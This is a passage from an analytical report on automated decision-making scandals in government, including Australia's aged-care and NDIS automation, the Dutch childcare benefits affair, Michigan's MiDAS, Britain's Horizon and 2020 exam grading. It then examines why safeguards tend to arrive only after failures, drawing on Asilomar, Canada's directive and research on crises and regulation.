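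Anderson found that the department had not complied with either of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. The finding on recommendation 17.1 is hard to dispute, because the department published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool became mandatory. Anderson said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the tool's results. The finding on recommendation 17.2 seems less fair, because no single department can create an auditor for the whole government.

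Anderson asked for a law that would let decision-makers substitute their own result when the tool's is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, 14 months after the tool became mandatory. It has also ordered an independent review, due in the first half of 2027.

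### Automated judgement in disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities. In 2023 Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible, rejected comparisons between its assessments and Robodebt, saying that a person stayed involved and could alter the plans. In 2026 the government proposed a law that would allow much more automation.

The bill let the head of the agency that runs the NDIS use computer programs for decisions that involve discretion or an "evaluative judgement". Brennan and colleagues had not found any earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. They use an imaginary benefit to explain how these decisions differ from simpler ones. If the only condition is that a person's name appears on a database of citizens, a computer can check the list as well as a person can. But deciding how much help someone with several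 disabilities needs to live independently involves weighing facts that do not lead to one correct answer.

The government said the powers would support "high quality, efficient and timely services" and spoke of automating low-value, routine claims that meet clear criteria. Santow and Sacher had little objection to that kind of automation, which they compared to using a calculator. But they objected that the bill went much further than this purpose required, and that it removed the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior official. Instead, the agency head could step in at their discretion. Santow and Sacher wrote that immigration officials use powers of that kind only in highly exceptional cases.

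The bill was therefore broader than the government's purpose required, and a clause limited to routine claims would have closed most of the gap. Santow and Sacher made these criticisms in May and June 2026, before the final votes. According to *Robodebt encore*, a strongly critical article by Weisenberger (2026), the Senate passed the bill on 18 August and it became law two days later. Weisenberger wrote that the law still gave decision-making powers to computers and took away the right of appeal.

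The agency might use these powers cautiously and automate only payments and simple claims for years. But Parliament authorised the automation before it had decided on general rules for it, so any limits would depend mainly on the minister and the agency's head.

### New proposals in 2026

The trouble in aged care revived the Royal Commission's ideas. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in national agencies. This was one of five priorities for AI safety, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. It came three years after the Royal Commission's recommendation and 18 months after the consultation closed. By then the Senate had passed a bill, against the government's wishes, to let assessors override the aged-care tool, but the lower house had not passed it.

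On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, introduced a bill to put safeguards on automated decisions across the national government before another system fails. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions and tell people when software has made a decision about them. High-risk decisions would need human oversight and a way to override the result, and people would have a right to a fast review. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the separate repair in aged care as "damage control" that does nothing to stop the same failure in another agency.

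Chaney also argued for automation, telling Parliament that, done well, it could process routine decisions faster and more consistently than people and leave officials more time for complex cases, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported. More than 80 percent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but this is limited evidence of public opinion because the respondents were about 760 residents of her own electorate who chose to take part in a consultation.

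The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, published its own warning, *Computer Says No*, on 5 November. The report's eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems, and an independent body with the power to inspect and investigate them. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), an account by the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức, also reports the centre's claim that the aged-care tool regularly underestimates what people need. The Ombudsman's report supports the centre's complaint about overrides but not a claim about how often the results are wrong.

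The centre published its report seven years after the court order that ended any doubt about Robodebt's legality. At that point, the Attorney-General's Department had not said when it would release a draft framework, and Chaney's bill was still before the lower house. Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support.

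## What changed after the Dutch, Michigan and British automation scandals?

The Netherlands, Michigan and Britain all ended the harmful practices and paid compensation, but they did less to control the software. The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms, and Michigan required a person to decide whether a benefit claimant had committed fraud. The British Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions that rested on a faulty accounting system, but it did not change the legal presumption that had helped prosecutors win them. In autumn 2026, criminal courts in England and Wales still presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone had evidence to the contrary.

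Like Robodebt, all three schemes made people disprove a computer-generated claim. England's exam-grading algorithm of August 2020 was not used to accuse anyone, and the government dropped it after four days.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases and scored each application on how likely it was to contain mistakes or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them. For several years the model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

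The model only selected people for checks, and the debts came from a very strict reading of the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €100 of her own payments might therefore owe €10,000. The authority refused normal payment plans to people it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and it deducted debts from their other benefits.

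The software was only partly to blame. In the case that first became public, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families in 2014 because its fraud team suspected the childminding agency they used. That decision did not depend on a risk score. The model did harm by sending more families into a process in which a small mistake could ruin them, and the official who was supposed to check its choice had little basis for disagreeing with it.

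Harsh recovery lasted from the mid-2000s until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned its strict reading of the law. By then the families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had been fighting the authority for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 300 families in 2017, and from 2018 journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, along with two members of parliament, uncovered the rest of the scandal. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards the parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. Australian officials had similarly failed to act on legal advice against income averaging.

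A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The report blamed the courts and parliament itself as well as the government, which resigned on 15 January 2021. A second committee, which had the stronger powers of a full parliamentary inquiry, reached a similarly broad judgement in February 2024.

### The algorithm register and the compensation

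In 2020 the Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law, which lets officials depart from the rules when the result would be grossly unfair. The tax authority stopped using its risk model the same year. These changes dealt with the cause of the ruinous debts. The algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use, followed in December 2022, almost nine years after the authority stopped benefits for the first 300 families.

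An entry in the register explains what an algorithm is for and what data it uses. A journalist who read that a benefits model used citizenship data would have known what to ask. The register would have been less useful to a parent facing a demand for €10,000, because it describes systems and does not tell people when one has selected them. Taking part was also not a legal duty when the register opened, so a public body could leave out anything embarrassing. Even so, Dutch officials were ahead of their Australian counterparts, most of whom still disclosed nothing on their agencies' websites three years later.

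Compensation has proved harder than either reform. In late 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to each victim after only a light check, because parents had already waited for years. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarised the findings, which came from seven people closely involved in the assessments. At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this too, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

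The ministry is not asking for the money back. Reclaiming it would have meant sending large bills to people who had relied on an official decision, which is how the scandal began. A light check was also defensible in 2020, because the state had disbelieved honest parents for the previous decade. But a government that pays everyone who might be a victim needs a way to notice when its check approves too many ineligible people, and the warnings should have served that purpose.

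By mid-2026 the Dutch government had finished nearly all the full assessments of individual cases, according to the official progress report in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It still had to settle extra compensation for people whose losses exceeded the standard payments. Victims can claim this through an online service, which may make an offer within a month, or by telling their story to a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which takes about three months. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, although it is slower and has a waiting list in some regions.

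In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month, a pace at which it would finish around the middle of 2029. To make every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027, it needed to complete at least 675 a month. Sandra Palmen, who had written the ignored memo nine years earlier, was now the state secretary responsible for the repair and was trying to speed it up. Members of parliament complained in October that she had no concrete plan, and Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that the government was likely to miss its target. The same week, the cabinet sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps and time limits for parents and local councils (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

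Money cannot repair some of the damage. Since 2005, courts have taken more than 3,500 children from parents who had got into financial trouble through wrongful fraud accusations and repayment demands, and only about 5 percent have returned home, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. This doesn't prove that the debts caused each removal. Families wanted a state commission to re-examine their files for that reason, but for now the commission will give only a general verdict.

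In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of a victim of the Dutch benefits scandal, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The benefits authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight benefit years, some of it correctly. It then seized part of her pay, leaving her €1,359 of about €3,718 a month. She received €197,092 in compensation, and the children got €6,000 to €8,000 each under a fixed scheme. The court ruled that the state should have foreseen the harm to the whole family, but it called the case exceptional, so most other children cannot rely on the ruling.

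### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which had cost $47 million. It compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers said they had paid them. When the two did not match, MiDAS could find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. It also searched old claims, some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

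Part of the fault was income averaging. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread it evenly over the weeks. Australia used income averaging for Robodebt two years later.

After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. It treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, so a person accused of overclaiming $3,000 owed $15,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest. The state could then collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

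David Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had written to the wrong address, found against him by default and demanded more than $25,000. Bridge Michigan reported that Jason Doss had lost more than $14,000 from his pay by February 2017. The agency said he still owed nearly $70,000, almost all of it penalty and interest.

The state later reviewed more than 20,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself and reversed 93 percent of them. That figure covers only cases that no employee had examined, though people often quote it as the system's overall error rate. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which employees had played some part. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the share reversed that year at 47.5 percent. If that rate held for the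 whole group, about 13,000 more people had been wrongly accused, for a total of roughly 33,000.

Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, but only to nearly 50%. The comparison is rough because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff. But an employee who starts with a computer-generated accusation and an unanswered questionnaire has little evidence to work with, and the default rule was just as unfair when a person applied it.

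### What Michigan changed

Claimants and the lawyers who represented them at appeals exposed the problem, and some of them sued in federal court in 2015. That August, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, 22 months after the practice began. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and keep holding off on collecting debts while claimants appealed. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) described several of these measures as existing practice.

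State legislators then put the main safeguard into law. The agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has spotted a discrepancy, and an employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted on purpose. Legislators also cut the penalty for a first offence from four times the overpayment to the amount of the overpayment. The lower penalty is the more dependable safeguard because it applies generally, while the quality of an employee's examination depends on how much time they have.

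Compensation took much longer. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, also began in 2015. The plaintiffs argued that the state had seized pay and tax refunds without due process, meaning it had not first given them a fair chance to answer the accusation. The state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages from it. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the state's first argument in 2019 and its second in 2022, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

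A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. About 3,200 people shared the money, and their lawyer said all of them would get back more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

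A cutoff date partly explains the gap. Only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, according to a Detroit newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. Many of those left out had already received refunds through the agency's reviews, but refunds do not compensate people for losing a home or going bankrupt.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency made the opposite mistake and paid billions of dollars to people who were committing fraud. Nobody has shown that the new safeguards caused these losses, and emergency programmes in many states lost large sums to fraud. The losses explain why an agency would want software to search for fraud, which the 2017 changes still allow.

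### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon was the accounting system the Post Office installed in its British branches from 1999. The computer company Fujitsu built and ran it. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, who ran them as small businesses under a contract that made them responsible for losses. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If it calculated £30,000 and the subpostmaster counted £22,000, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the £8,000 difference.

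The Post Office's Horizon accounting system sometimes made errors. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording £8,000 in cash. Each further press of Enter recorded the sum again, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

This report counts Horizon's shortfall figure as an automated decision because it in effect settled whether a subpostmaster was a thief, although the software never labelled anyone as one. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions and often had no other evidence. Some subpostmasters paid the shortfall from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance, because they could not otherwise open the next day, and then pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

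Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, according to *Technology in disputes* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* first reported the stories of seven of the subpostmasters in May 2009. They formed a campaign group that year and eventually sued. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them proving that Horizon was at fault, according to *Computer Weekly*'s *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls.

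The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but it had to consider each case separately. Parliament quashed most of the rest in a single act on 24 May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous. Ministers accepted that the act would probably clear some people who were guilty. The Dutch government had made a similar choice with its €30,000 payments, also because checking every case would have kept too many innocent people waiting. A police investigation of the Post Office was still under way in 2026.

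### How the law came to trust computers

English law once had a safeguard against this problem. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer record from criminal trials unless the party using it could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repealing the section. It argued that most errors came from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little about, and that nobody could realistically certify that a large network was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

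Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly. *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a note from the Expert Witness Institute, explains that this presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it did not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, so subpostmasters had to point to a fault before they could get the records that would have revealed one.

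Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, and a Fujitsu employee could presumably have said the same of Horizon. But prosecutors would still have had to find a witness to vouch for the system, whom the defence could cross-examine. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in policing and the courts, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because newer software produces probabilities rather than simple records.

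When it announced a consultation in January 2025, the Ministry of Justice attributed the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" rather than to the presumption that computers are reliable. On that view, prosecutors who hide error logs would do so under any rule. Prosecutors did hide them, but the presumption made it much easier, because a prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable cannot win by saying nothing about its faults.

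### The state of reform in 2026

Members of the House of Lords have tried repeatedly to change the rule. Baroness Kidron proposed overturning the presumption in both civil and criminal cases (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*), but the bill became law in 2025 without her amendment. The Ministry of Justice's consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which closed in April 2025, noted that the current principles were more than two decades old.

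The next attempt was an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported it in a briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill*. The amendment would have abolished the presumption that computers work correctly. A court could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, it would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026 after talks with the minister.

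In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He also summarised a letter in which she had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He pointed out that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

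The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of judges and lawyers, writes the rules. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That is a serious objection to a universal requirement, since computers are involved in everything from speeding fines to complex fraud. It is a weak objection to the withdrawn amendment, which would have required proof mainly where somebody had a reasonable challenge, so a driver who did not dispute the camera's reading would have been fined as before.

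The committee approved some draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts were meant to help courts apply the existing law on hearsay (statements made outside court) to evidence from computer systems. They would not abolish the presumption, and procedural rules probably could not, because it is part of the common law, which judges have developed. At its June meeting the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether courts admit expert evidence, because that is also a matter of common law.

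The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not include the hearsay changes either. This was more than 17 years after *Computer Weekly*'s first article and nearly seven years after the High Court found Horizon at fault.

### The grading algorithm of 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In England the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It expected the estimates to be generous, so for most classes it set the grades from the ranking and a statistical model. The model started from the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams.

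A pupil's grade therefore depended heavily on the results of earlier pupils at the school. If nobody there had recently earned the top grade in physics, the best physics pupil in the year would probably not get it either, unless that year's group had unusually strong earlier results. The method worked badly for small classes, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' estimates for them. This tended to help private schools, which have more small classes.

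England published its A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered about 39 percent of the grades that teachers had estimated. Pupils protested over the weekend, and on Monday the government replaced the model's grades with the teachers' estimates wherever those were higher.

The failure became visible quickly because hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning and could compare them. Teachers could also see how the model had changed their estimates. Newspapers had no reason to doubt a pupil who said a grade was unfair, whereas a subpostmaster with £8,000 missing looked like a thief. University places depended on the outcome within days, so ministers could not wait for a review.

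England published its grades despite warnings. A committee of members of parliament had raised concerns about fairness in July, and Scotland had abandoned its own version of the model two days before England published. The quick withdrawal also replaced one kind of error with another. About 38 percent of grades that year were A or A*, the two highest, compared with about 25 percent in 2019, and some universities had to find room for far more students than they had planned. The government did not use a similar model in 2021, when it cancelled exams again and relied on teachers' assessments.

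### Why some harms lasted so long

| Case | How long the practice ran | Who exposed it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Parents, their lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | Hardship clause, compensation, algorithm register |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | No fraud findings by computer alone, lower penalties, damages for some |
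| Horizon, Britain | 1999 to 2015 | Subpostmasters and *Computer Weekly* | Convictions quashed, compensation; presumption unchanged |
| Exam grades, England | 13 to 17 August 2020 | Pupils and teachers | Model withdrawn |

The harm lasted longest where victims were scattered, disbelieved, and made to prove their innocence. Each condition makes the others worse. Post Office staff told subpostmasters who rang for help that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and those who believed this were less likely to look for others. A subpostmaster who could not find others had only her own account to set against the computer's records. When she then lost in court or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, the Post Office could treat the result as more evidence that Horizon worked. Dutch parents faced something similar while the highest court upheld the tax authority's reading of the law.

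Michigan only partly fits this pattern. Its claimants were just as isolated, and the presumption against them was at least as strong, but the automated findings stopped after 22 months. This was probably in part because the same few lawyers handled many of the appeals and noticed the pattern early. The federal government also sets standards for state unemployment agencies, so it had the authority to object. The Post Office investigated, prosecuted and held the computer records itself, and subpostmasters had no outside body with similar authority to turn to until they could afford to sue.

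The 22 months also cover only the time when MiDAS decided cases alone. The state was still taking money from Jason Doss's pay a year and a half later. Similarly, British prosecutions stopped in 2015 but most convictions stood until 2024, and Dutch parents will probably still be waiting for compensation in 2028.

The table also includes only failures that somebody exposed. When the victims of an automated system are few, poor and unaware of one another, their complaints may never cause a scandal, so the longest-running failures could well be missing.

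## Do safeguards always wait for a failure, and why do they so often?

Safeguards sometimes come before a failure. Biologists restricted their own genetic experiments in 1975 without an accident to prompt them, and France limited automated judgements of people in 1978. Most recorded safeguards still came after a failure, partly because failures that were prevented go unrecorded. Someone had often designed or recommended these late safeguards years earlier, so the people in charge were more unwilling to act than unsure what to do.

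### What a list of scandals leaves out

Inquiries, court judgments and newspapers record failures, and a benefits system that pays the right amounts does not prompt an inquiry. The public knows about Citigroup's hard blocks only because part of a mistaken order got past them in May 2022. The same blocks may have stopped many smaller errors that no regulator had reason to describe.

This gap can make late safeguards look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 agencies automate their decisions. Sixty build in good safeguards from the start, and three of those still have a scandal. The other 40 build in none, and 20 of those have a scandal and then add safeguards. A study of the 23 scandals would find that safeguards came late in 20 of them, or 87 percent. But 60 of the 80 agencies that ended up with safeguards had them from the start.

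The share of safeguards that were added only after a failure is unknown. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon became famous because they failed, so although they are good evidence of how safeguards come to be added late, they can't reliably show how often this happens.

A list of safeguards omits failures that led to no safeguard. It also omits safeguards that were adopted early and later removed, such as the English rule on computer evidence that Parliament repealed while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

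### Safeguards that seem to have come first

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had a year to comply. Before a new system goes live, the department must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and how its decisions could affect people. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, a person has to make the final decision.

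Canada had no scandal on the scale of Robodebt before the directive, but its drafters had warnings. By 2018 newspapers had reported wrong debts in Australia and false fraud findings in Michigan, and in September 2018 researchers at the University of Toronto published a critical report on Canada's use of automation in immigration. It is hard to say how much these reports influenced the directive. The directive applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, which probably made it easier to adopt early.

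France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Other public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The European Union included a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive, and the right in today's General Data Protection Regulation descends from it. The French law followed a scandal, but one over a plan that had not yet harmed anyone. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link its files on each citizen through a single identity number. After an outcry, the government set up the commission whose work led to the law.

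The Asilomar conference is a clearer exception. In 1971 colleagues objected to an experiment planned by the American biochemist Paul Berg, who wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Berg postponed the work, and in 1974 he and other leading researchers asked biologists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions in each experiment to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.

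No recombinant organism had escaped or made anyone ill. But the biologists knew of ordinary laboratory infections, and the same monkey virus had already turned up in polio vaccine given to millions of people, so they had reason to take the danger seriously. Circumstances were also unusually favourable to a pause, because few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same public funders, and the people whose work would be interrupted were the ones who understood the hazard.

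The EU introduced rules on testing trading algorithms before Europe had a crash on the scale of the American flash crash. It proposed them in October 2011, adopted them in 2014 as part of a directive called MiFID II, and applied them from January 2018. They require firms to test their algorithms before using them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. But the proposal came 17 months after the American crash, which had made automated trading a political issue in both the United States and Europe.

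American drug approval may be the best-known system of control before use, and it began after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. That law later largely protected the United States from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used it to refuse the drug approval. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the harm from thalidomide became known.

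Of these cases, only Asilomar, and probably Canada's directive, began without a scandal or disaster. A frightening plan was enough to prompt the French law, and a crash abroad prompted Europe's trading rules, but the United States required approval for drugs only after people there had died.

### How often rules follow crises

Researchers have measured both the share of new rules that follow a crisis and the share of crises that lead to new rules.

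Most major stock market rules have followed crashes. The legal historian Stuart Banner studied 300 years of English and American markets in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997). In 18th-century England, all securities regulation, and even every proposal for it, came immediately after a long fall in prices. The first significant American law followed a crash in 1792, and the federal laws of the early 1930s followed the crash of 1929. Banner called this a general trend with exceptions in both directions. He found no burst of regulation that could plausibly be traced to the telegraph or the telephone, though both technologies made trading much faster.

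The evidence from counts of company scandals is weaker. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (2018), Hail, Tahoun and Wang searched newspapers and legal records from 26 countries and found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations between 1800 and 2015. Over the whole period, past scandals helped to predict new regulations, even after they allowed for past regulations. This link was significant in 14 of the 26 countries when they tested each separately. The link appeared only after 1946 and vanished in the early 1970s.

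Regulators may have kept reacting to scandals even though the pattern disappeared. After 1970 the 26 countries together had about 33 scandals and 15 new regulations a year. Almost every rule therefore came soon after one scandal and soon before another, so the test could hardly separate rules that followed scandals from rules that preceded them. Hail and colleagues also found that regulations predicted later scandals. Firms may have moved their misconduct to areas the new rules didn't cover, or the rules may have turned conduct that people used to tolerate into a scandal.

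Banking law is the most disputed area. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Congress always answers a financial crisis with laws that increase regulation, which she calls an "iron law". In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), she examined 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three banking crises or within two years after one ended. Ten of the 25 met that test.

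So most of the important banking laws were not driven by a crisis. But the crisis periods, as she defined them, covered only 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed these laws at twice the rate during those periods as outside them. The crisis laws also contained more regulation, though one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. Her definition of a crisis period is broad. The savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, in which many small American lenders failed, lasts ten years with the two extra years included, and six of the ten crisis-driven laws come from it.

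Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by citations, roughly as a search engine ranks web pages, and concluded that the crisis explanation fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less. Romano replied that shortcomings in their list made it unsuitable for testing her claim. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which Conti-Brown co-wrote, studied seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and found that close elections, a merger of very large banks and a pandemic had also prompted legislation. This is good evidence that financial laws can pass without a financial crisis. It is weaker evidence that they can pass without any shock, since a merger or a pandemic is also a shock.

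Few disasters seem to lead to reform. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in disaster policy over the following years. Countries that had suffered more, or more severe, disasters than usual improved their policies no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Governments graded their own policies from 1 to 5, so a government that discovered its weaknesses in a flood might have given itself a lower grade. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the common belief that disasters produce reform.

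A failure therefore makes a new rule more likely, most clearly in securities markets, but often no new rule follows. A good explanation has to account for both.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The simplest explanation is that nobody knows what to guard against until it happens. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies that would be cheap to correct if they turned out badly.

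Before 2012, few people would have thought to guard against a stock market failure caused by a retired function on one of Knight Capital's eight servers. The market access rule shows how entrenched practices can delay safeguards, because by 2011 so many brokers were trading without the required controls that the SEC had to give them more time to comply.

The dilemma is much weaker for general limits. A broker in 2005 could have foreseen that a runaway program might exceed the firm's capital, even without imagining the Power Peg fault. In some cases the harm was foreseeable in detail. Before Robodebt began, Australian government lawyers had warned that income averaging did not fit the law.

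The order of events after a failure is also evidence that a lack of knowledge isn't the main reason safeguards come late. The exchanges adopted both the circuit breakers of 1988 and the single-stock pause of 2010 before investigators had agreed on the causes of the failures. If officials had been waiting to learn what to do, they would have acted after the investigation. Romano similarly complains that Congress passes its biggest financial laws when it knows least about what has just happened. Crises must therefore lead to safeguards for some reason other than the knowledge they provide.

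### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists who worked on health and transport policy in the 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists work on their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. When a problem becomes urgent and the political mood is right, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem.

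On this view, safeguards added after a failure should often be based on ideas that existed before it, and several are. The economist Milton Friedman gave similar advice to others who, like him, wanted less regulation. He wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", as quoted in *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*. That essay accepts his account of most major policy change but doubts that only a crisis can produce it.

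An old idea may not suit the new problem. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano describes crisis laws as "off-the-rack solutions often poorly fashioned to the problem at hand". The American drug law of 1962 is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices. The thalidomide disaster was about safety, but the most important new requirement in the law that followed was proof that a drug worked. That rule turned out to be valuable, so a law can fit its crisis poorly and still be good. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes Romano's premise and reports that the people who promote an idea rarely get it through Congress without substantial changes.

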